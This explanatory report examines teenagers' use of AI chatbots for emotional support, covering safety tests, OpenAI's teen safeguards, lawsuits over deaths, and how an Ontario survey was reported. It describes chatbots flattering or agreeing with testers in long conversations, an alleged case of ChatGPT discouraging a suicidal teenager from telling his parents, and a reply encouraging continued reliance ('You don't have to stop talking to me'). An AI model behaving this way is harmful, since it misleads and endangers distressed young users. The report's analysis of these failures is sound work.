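Long conversations are still a weak point. Models averaged 74.2% when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the user sent several, though the longer conversations may simply have been harder. In a separate exercise, testers tried to make one model fail in conversations of about 40 exchanges. They succeeded in 18 of 20, most often by getting it to flatter them or agree with them when it shouldn't have. Few teenagers would push a chatbot that hard on purpose, but someone who returns to the same worry for hours might have a similar effect.

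Northeastern University reports that its researchers tested eight popular chatbots and found that the protections companies had introduced for suicide were missing for nearly every other mental health condition, including eating disorders and insomnia.

Even good results in a crisis test are little evidence of how well a chatbot handles most affective use. Tests of suicide safeguards don't cover a student who asks how to make up with a friend, for example. In September 2026, OpenAI released a benchmark meant to go beyond emergencies, developed with help from more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Its broader scope better matches what the Ontario students were asked about, but outside researchers would need to confirm how well OpenAI's own models do on it.

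### Safeguards for minors

Companies have taken different approaches to users under 18. Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults, and Character.AI has removed open-ended chat for minors, according to Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. OpenAI instead adapts ChatGPT for minors. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it said it would identify minors with a program that estimates users' ages. On 18 August 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Under OpenAI's rules for this age group, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

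*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, compares ChatGPT's replies before and after the launch. The institute's researchers sent the same 390 mental health prompts in both periods, from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis line, a professional or another medical resource.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
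|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of the three resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Named a crisis line, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Named a crisis line, depression prompts only | 63% | 3% |
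| Named a crisis line, substance use prompts only | 4% | 58% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to only about six prompts, so it could easily be due to chance. The fall in crisis-line referrals for depression is far too large for that, but a crisis line isn't always the best suggestion for someone who is depressed and not in immediate danger. The fall for suicide and self-harm is more worrying. The institute wants at least 95% of such replies to include some resource, and only 88% did in each period. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the new teen features may not have caused the differences.

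The institute's clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT refused to help a tester hide signs of an eating disorder and repeatedly told her to tell her mother and see a doctor. Replies were about half as long as before, which may help someone in distress, but their reading level rose from about eighth grade to tenth.

Nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. In 2025, Common Sense Media had criticised chatbots for ending replies with questions that keep teenagers talking. But some of the lost questions were useful, such as whether a teenager who had felt faint was still dizzy. ChatGPT still sometimes sounded like a friend. When a tester wrote that other friends thought the tester talked to it too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking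 to me."

Parents who link their account to their teenager's are supposed to get an alert when ChatGPT detects a serious risk. The researchers set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on them for up to an hour, but received no alerts. They received four alerts during weeks of other tests. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after it came within an hour.

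In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI responds that a link takes several hours to become active and that the researchers didn't wait long enough. The institute confirmed that it had linked some accounts for less than the roughly three hours required, but said that others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. It did not say how many were in each group. Accounts whose links weren't active yet can't be used to judge how well alerts work, so the evidence for the institute's conclusion is weaker than "more than a dozen" suggests.

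The researchers also registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and used them for a week as young teenagers would. They mentioned being 13 and attending middle school. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged their age but never switched the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI's system partly relies on patterns of use, so it might need more than a week, but a child who lies about their age at sign-up could go without these protections for at least a week.

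Alerts also can't reach a parent whose account isn't linked, and a teenager can undo the link at any time. Teenagers who keep their chatbot use secret may be among the least likely to accept a link.

The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable" risk for everyone under 18, although it found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in its tests. The rating gives great weight to rare but severe outcomes and to safeguards that parents might rely on. The institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

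Common Sense Media tested five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges and concluded in *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) that they were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots. But it also found that explicit disclosures in mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Faster alerts are therefore possible, at least for a small service.

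### Lawsuits over deaths and crises

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which tracks the court records, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, so the accounts below are allegations.

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship. The company argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech. On 20 May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

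A trial might have tested that claim, but Character.AI settled with the family through mediation. Moen reports that the settled cases against the company were dismissed in October 2026. KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy the same month and plans to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million. The bankruptcy doesn't show that the families were right, especially since the company also had serious trouble earning revenue, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

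The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from telling them how he felt. Northeastern University reports that OpenAI called his death "tragic" in a court filing but denied responsibility. The company has since strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards around suicide and self-harm.

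In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, all against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight American states sued the company the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The eight complaints are therefore not independent investigations. According to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, Google also faces lawsuits from families who say a chatbot encouraged a relative to harm themselves, and both Google and OpenAI deny the allegations.

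Unlike surveys, reports of individual harm can include a record of what the chatbot wrote. A transcript that shows a chatbot discouraging a suicidal teenager from talking to his parents is strong evidence that this can happen and that it is dangerous. If the teenager died, it is harder to establish whether different replies would have prevented his death.

The number of cases isn't a measure of how often chatbots cause such harm. Suppose two million teenagers confide in chatbots, and 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. About 100 of the users would then die each year for those reasons, and more would if distressed teenagers were more likely to use chatbots. Some of their families would find long conversations with a chatbot on their child's phone. Other families might never find such conversations, so the lawsuits could also miss cases in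 which a chatbot did contribute.

These cases also can't explain why 57.7% of affective users in the Ontario survey scored above the clinical threshold. Even if every allegation in the lawsuits is true, the lawsuits concern a few extreme outcomes, while thousands of students in the survey had common symptoms such as worry and low mood. Scripted tests can't explain the figure either, because they don't show what the students asked, how the chatbots replied or how the students felt before and afterwards.

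### Accounts of being helped

Accounts of chatbots helping young people are less detailed than accounts of harm, because a girl who calms down after talking to a chatbot has no reason to contact a lawyer or a journalist. Most accounts of help are short survey answers, and they rarely come with transcripts. MindSite News reports that many of the young people Surgo Health surveyed valued chatbots as "a source of instant, judgement-free support", although their overall ratings were mixed.

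Some of the help is practical. McKenzie Craig, the teenager who uses a chatbot to prioritise her tasks, apparently finds it useful, but she can't know how she would have felt if she had prioritised them herself or asked a friend.

Saanvi Aroro, a 21-year-old student and mental health campaigner in California, told MindSite News that chatbots are quicker and easier to reach than a therapist, and that users don't have to worry that saying the wrong thing will bring the police to their door. She thinks it is reasonable to use a chatbot when no other care is available. Aroro lost one of her closest friends to suicide when she was 15, before today's chatbots existed. She thinks her friends would probably have used them, but she isn't sure it would have helped.

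## How the finding was reported and what to do with it

The University of Ottawa's statement includes two cautions against inferring cause, one in a quote from Bonnesen and one near the end. But its opening sentence uses the word "warns", which fits a finding of harm better than a finding of an association. News outlets that drew on the study varied in how much of this caution they kept.

### What the press kept and changed

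The Canadian broadcaster CBC kept Vaillancourt's caution about cause. In Longwoods' *As more teens turn to AI for emotional support*, which reproduces the start of the CBC's report, the caution comes in the paragraph after "twice as likely". El Litoral's *Chatbots y salud mental* (2026), from Argentina, called the finding an association and reported that 57.7% and 29.2% came from an unadjusted analysis, which isn't explicit in the university's statement. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* ran that statement almost word for word, under a headline that gave how many students used chatbots and made no claim about cause.

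The White Hatter predicted that headlines would eventually claim chatbots were causing mental health problems in children. Emarat Al Youm, from the United Arab Emirates, came close on 2 September, two days after the study appeared. The headline of its article *دراسة تحذر* (2026) translates as "Study warns: AI chatbots threaten children's mental health". The article's opening is more accurate than the headline, as it describes a worrying association.

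Other changes were smaller. The CBC report's summary line, as given in *As more teens turn to AI for emotional support* (MacFarlane, 2026), describes one in five students as turning to chatbots for "mental health advice", which is narrower than what the survey asked about. *Youth are turning to AI for mental health support* (Tsui, 2026), an article from the University of British Columbia, applies the figure to "Canadian youth", although the students came from four Ontario school boards.

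B.T., which interviewed Bonnesen, reports that the emotional problems score came from seven questions and ran from 0 to 14, with a clinical threshold of 7. A student who answered "sometimes" to all seven would reach the threshold, which helps explain why about 35% of the students did. B.T. describes such a score as a possible sign that a young person needs further assessment or support. Horváth writes that symptoms above the threshold probably indicate a diagnosable disorder, though they are not a diagnosis in themselves. B.T.'s description is safer, because a threshold this easy to reach will include many students without a disorder.

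In interviews, the researchers also gave opinions that may be right but that the survey did not test. According to Medimap's *One in Five Students Is Asking a Chatbot for Emotional Advice*, Vaillancourt believes something is usually already wrong when a young person turns to a chatbot. Bonnesen told B.T. that she is worried because chatbots are good at imitating empathy and telling users what they want to hear, and because some young people have already come to harm.

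### "More likely to use" and "more strongly linked"

The accounts disagree most about which groups had the strongest link between affective use and emotional problems. 林 reports a stronger link among gender-diverse students, but this contradicts Medical Dialogues, and 林 probably confused the strength of the link with the rate of use. Both 林 and Emarat Al Youm report a stronger link among girls and racialised students.

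Their agreement is not much evidence, because both cite the *New York Post* and may have taken the mistake from it.

Medimap gives the rates of use: 34.2% of gender-diverse students, 27.2% of girls and 14.2% of boys. These figures are plausible. If 3% of the students were gender-diverse and the rest were evenly split between girls and boys, the overall rate would be

0.03 × 34.2 + 0.485 × 27.2 + 0.485 × 14.2 ≈ 21.1%

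which matches the published total. B.T. also has the same figure as Medimap for schoolwork use, 43.2%, so Medimap probably had access to the study's detailed results.

An example with Medimap's rates of use and otherwise invented figures shows how the group with the higher rate can have the weaker link:

| | Share who are affective users | Users above the threshold | Non-users above the threshold | Ratio |
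|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 14.2% | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Gender-diverse students | 34.2% | 78% | 60% | 1.3 |

Here, learning that a gender-diverse student uses a chatbot for support reveals less than learning the same about a boy.

Medical Dialogues' wording is muddled. It describes an association between AI use and gender identity that is "less pronounced" for gender-diverse students than for boys. Since it also reports that gender-diverse students used AI more, it almost certainly means the link between AI use and emotional problems. Medical Dialogues doesn't report how strong that link was among girls or racialised students, so the newspapers could be right about those groups, but the confusion over gender-diverse students is a reason to doubt that they are.

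This mistake might lead a school to believe that chatbots are especially harmful to gender-diverse students and to focus on getting them off chatbots, when the figures point more to a high level of distress in the whole group.

### How good a warning sign is it?

Bonnesen suggests that affective use might be a sign that a young person needs more human connection and support, while Medical Dialogues calls it a "clear indicator" of distress. The study's counts support Bonnesen's description better.

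About 35% of Ontario students were above the threshold, compared with about 58% of those who had used a chatbot for support and 29% of those who had not. Learning that a student has used a chatbot for support therefore gives an adult some reason for concern, but learning that a student has not gives very little reassurance. About two in three of the students above the threshold had not used a chatbot for support.

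"Above the threshold" also doesn't mean "has a disorder". Suppose that 10% of students have an anxiety disorder or depression, and that they are 2.5 times as likely as others to use a chatbot for support, like the students above the threshold in Ontario. The share of users with a disorder would then be

(0.10 × 2.5) ÷ (0.10 × 2.5 + 0.90) ≈ 22%

A parent who finds such a conversation on a child's phone has a good reason to ask how the child is, but shouldn't assume the child is ill. A parent who already knows that the child is lonely learns less from it. If half of lonely students who don't confide in chatbots were above the threshold, the adjusted ratio of 1.26 would mean that about 63% of otherwise similar students who do confide in them were above it.

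Most adults never see the sign at all. In RAND's November 2025 survey, only 16.4% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told a trusted adult. If the same were true in Ontario, and those who told an adult were as distressed as other users, adults would have learned about

8,408 × 0.164 × 0.577 ≈ 800 students

above the threshold, or about 6% of all those above it. Waiting for students to mention their chatbot use would miss nearly everyone who might need help.

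Asking every student the seven questions about symptoms would be more direct than asking about chatbots, and would take a school counsellor about as long. The questions would flag roughly 350 students in a school of 1,000, far more than one counsellor could see, so the school would need a higher cut-off or a second round of questions. Pierre Orbe, principal of DeWitt Clinton High School in New York City, gives students a well-being questionnaire and thinks schools can use such information to identify the vulnerable teenagers most likely to turn to a chatbot (Education Week, 2025). If Ontario is typical, most distressed students won't have turned to a chatbot, but the questionnaire could still identify them.

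For a clinician, chatbot use adds little to the question of whether a patient is distressed. The students above the threshold were 2.5 times as likely to be users as those below it, and 0.76 times as likely to be non-users. Statisticians call these figures *likelihood ratios*, and multiplying the odds of distress by one of them updates the odds. In a clinic where 70% of the teenagers are above the threshold, the results would be

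Before asking: 70 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.3 to 1, or 70%

If the patient uses a chatbot for support: 2.3 × 2.5 ≈ 5.8 to 1, or about 85%

If not: 2.3 × 0.76 ≈ 1.8 to 1, or about 64%

This assumes the school figures apply to patients, which they may not. In any case, a clinician will ask about symptoms directly. The better reason to ask about chatbots is to find out what advice the patient has been getting and whether it conflicts with the treatment.

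### What parents and professionals are advised to do

The study's researchers mostly recommend that adults talk with young people about their use of AI. In the university's statement, Vaillancourt wants parents, teachers and mental health professionals to ask why young people use it, and to treat its use for emotional support as a chance to talk without judgement. She also told reporters that adults need to show often and clearly that they are available, according to Medimap. Daphne Korczak, a co-author and child psychiatrist, wants family doctors to ask too, and to find out how young people use chatbots as well as why, Horváth reports.

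The White Hatter suggests asking a child whether they or their friends ever talk to AI when upset. "Do you use AI?" is too broad, because nearly everyone interacts with AI daily through things like predictive text and shopping recommendations, as the American Academy of Pediatrics' *How do teens use AI?* points out. The White Hatter's follow-up question is "What do you like about talking to it?" A girl who likes that it doesn't tell anyone may be worried about gossip, and one who likes that it is available at night may not be sleeping.

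The White Hatter advises parents against routinely inspecting their children's chats, because children who expect it may move the chats elsewhere or hide them better. That is plausible, since many already tell nobody about them. But when a parent has reason to fear that a child is in immediate danger, finding out quickly matters more than protecting the child's privacy.

Some clinicians emphasise supervision more. Consuelo Cagande, the child psychiatrist whom 林 cites, recommends that parents monitor chatbot use within reason and teach children that AI can be wrong. She thinks chatbots should only supplement help from doctors, teachers or school counsellors, and suggests that young people show a clinician what a chatbot told them before acting on it. According to Medimap's summary, Jason Nagata, a paediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, advises teenagers to decide on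 a goal and a rough time limit before opening the chatbot, check what it tells them, and notice whether their sleep changes.

Mental health professionals are also starting to think they should ask every young patient about chatbot use. An expert quoted in *More youths report using AI chatbots* expects clinicians to "routinely ask" whether patients have used chatbots for mental health problems. Moore and colleagues, two psychologists and a child psychiatrist, published guidelines for clinicians on teenagers' chatbot safety in 2025 and are now working on advice for parents. RAND's researchers, quoted in Psychiatric News' *One in five adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice*, say a chatbot's privacy may help young people avoid stigma, but see a risk if young people never tell a professional or trusted adult.

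This advice seems to come from professional experience rather than trials of such conversations. It makes sense whether distress leads to chatbot use or results from it. If distress came first, asking may uncover it, and if the chatbot is making things worse, the conversation is a chance to offer better support. The conversation could still backfire if a child feels interrogated, which is presumably why so many of these experts stress curiosity.

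American officials and charities have also called for action beyond the family. In July 2026, Stephanie Haridopolos of the US Surgeon General's office presented its Warning on the Harms of Screen Use at a briefing for congressional staff and others. The warning includes emerging concerns about children's interactions with chatbots, and she called for "urgent action to protect children at home, in schools, and across platforms". It is about screens in general, so it doesn't give separate evidence that confiding in chatbots is harmful.

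The Jed Foundation (2026), which organised the briefing, wants young people's experiences to be central to AI policy. Hanae Noirbent, one of its youth advisers, asked for safeguards against clear risks but also thought AI could be useful for directing people to help such as the 988 crisis line.

### Should teenagers avoid chatbots for support?

Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists went further, advising teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support at all after finding that the programs missed warning signs in long conversations. Supporters of restriction can argue that a product should be shown to be safe before children rely on it, especially if rare failures could be fatal. This argument doesn't require proof that chatbots caused the distress in Ontario. According to Medimap, Peter Selby, a senior scientist at CAMH in Toronto, asks which parents would knowingly send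 their child to an unqualified therapist.

Julie Robillard, a neuroscientist at the University of British Columbia, told Tsui that her biggest concern is that private companies develop most chatbots, and their interests may not match those of users. Her team found that many chatbots come with misleading claims about effectiveness, accessibility and confidentiality. A teenager who wrongly believes a conversation is confidential can't properly weigh its risks.

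Nagata worries about teenagers' social development because chatbots can imitate empathy without requiring a teenager to negotiate, compromise or work through a conflict. But he doesn't think it is realistic to expect teenagers to avoid chatbots, and would rather help young people get the benefits with less risk.

*Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 572 American parents, 76% of whom were uncomfortable with AI-powered treatment for their children. They cared most about accurate diagnosis, empathy, a medical professional's recommendation and confidentiality, and less about cost and waiting times. However, the survey asked about AI as treatment, and a parent who is uncomfortable with that might not mind their child asking ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend.

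The main argument against restriction is that many young people have little other support. Powell cites a report from Massachusetts in which young patients waited four months on average for an assessment, therapy or help with medication. Robillard adds that some young people face language or accessibility barriers, or live where suitable support doesn't exist. Vaillancourt accepts that a chatbot gives some isolated children at least something to turn to.

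Kyle MacDonald, a New Zealand psychotherapist, makes a related argument in *Why young people are turning to AI for support* (MacDonald, 2026). He describes chatbots as filling a gap in care more than replacing it, and suggests that a teenager may use one to rehearse what to say to a person. "But if we stop at warning, we miss the message," he writes. He thinks services should learn from what attracts young people to chatbots, such as speed and privacy. He also points out that a chatbot, unlike a good therapist, can't take responsibility for someone's well-being or notice how a patient has changed since last week.

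Supporters of restriction can reply that a shortage of therapists doesn't make a chatbot an adequate substitute. A teenager who feels slightly better after each conversation might put off joining the waiting list. The group with no other support may also be small, since very few students in the English survey relied on a chatbot alone. But that survey may understate how many would lose their main source of help, because it counted help from friends and family as support and found unusually few chatbot users.

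If a general-purpose chatbot refused every emotional message from a minor, a worried girl writing at 2 a.m. might take the refusal as one more rejection. She could also give a false age or switch to a program with fewer safeguards. A reply that briefly acknowledges the problem and helps her contact someone would avoid some of these risks, although it wouldn't satisfy people who want chatbots to stay out of children's emotional lives altogether.

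Chatbots designed and tested for treatment might eventually offer a better alternative. Horváth describes a randomised trial of 210 adults in which symptoms improved more among users of Therabot, a program from Dartmouth College, than among people on a waiting list. Horváth notes that this result can't be applied to children using ordinary chatbots. It does suggest that a good substitute for an unavailable therapist would need to be shown to work in its own trials, including trials with young people.

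Lawmakers have started to regulate chatbots. *Supplementary Report* (2026), a Virginia legislative report on chatbots used for companionship, counts around 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures that year, 16 of them signed into law. It links these bills to growing chatbot use, including for emotional support, but the count covers chatbot laws of all kinds. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, requires safeguards but does not forbid teenagers to confide in a chatbot. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a July commentary, argues that so many young people already use chatbots for mental health that the problem is no longer speculative, and it calls for rules to protect them.
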